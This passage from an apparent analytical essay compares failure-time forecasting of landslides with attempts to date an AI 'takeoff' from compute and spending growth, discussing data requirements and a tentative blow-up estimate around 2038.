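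### What makes a date usable, and whether AI data qualify

Dates from the growth equation are most useful when the same mechanism operates throughout the record and leads to a recognisable event. In a failing slope, damage weakens the rock and shifts the load onto what remains, until the slope gives way. Even this process can stop, as it did at La Clapière, and the 2026 date for population failed because the feedback changed. For AI compute, the mechanism that might produce a blow-up is AI doing AI research, which was absent for most of the record since 2010. Spending has a feedback from revenue to investment, but it also depends on borrowing and executives' expectations, and a widely believed forecast could change both of these. Neither series has an agreed event at the end. If "takeoff" can mean anything from faster growth to superintelligence, a forecast of it will be as hard to score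 as a forecast of the end of a bubble.

Forecasters use past events to estimate the exponent and to learn how often a method fails. Geologists have records of more than a hundred failures and can produce more by breaking samples in the laboratory. *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) uses such a collection to link the early stage of creep, well before the final acceleration, to the time of rupture. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026), the oscillating power law gave no reliable warning of network collapses that did not follow the formula, while a program trained on labelled examples detected all of them well ahead and raised no false alarms. AI has no past takeoffs, in either compute or spending, from which to estimate an exponent or train such a program.

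Frequent, accurate measurement is the condition that spending comes closest to meeting. Companies report it every quarter, although that gives only 15 figures from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Compute falls much further short, because developers have set only a handful of records since GPT-4 and each estimate may be off by a factor of three or more. At Preonzo, by contrast, instruments measured the cracks to a hundredth of a millimetre, and the Stampa analysis used data at four-hour intervals.

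The data must also reach close to the end, which can be checked without knowing the exponent. In the growth equation, the time left is 1/((p−1)g), so the growth rate g is inversely proportional to the time left whatever p is. The growth rate must therefore be four times its starting value when three-quarters of the wait is over, and 20 times when 95% is over. Bell and colleagues made their first and last simulated forecasts at those two points.

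Frontier training compute fails this check because its growth rate has fallen since 2018, so under the rule for the Hochvogel, nobody would calculate a date for it. Growth in the four largest builders' spending rose from 62% in 2024 to a planned 75% in 2026, a 1.16-fold increase in the continuous growth rate. If that rise is the start of a hyperbola, about a seventh of the time between the start of 2024 and the blow-up had passed by the start of 2026, which puts the blow-up around 2038 (own calculation). Even on the ideal price series, where the curve was exactly right, a date 12 years away would have a standard deviation of about six years.
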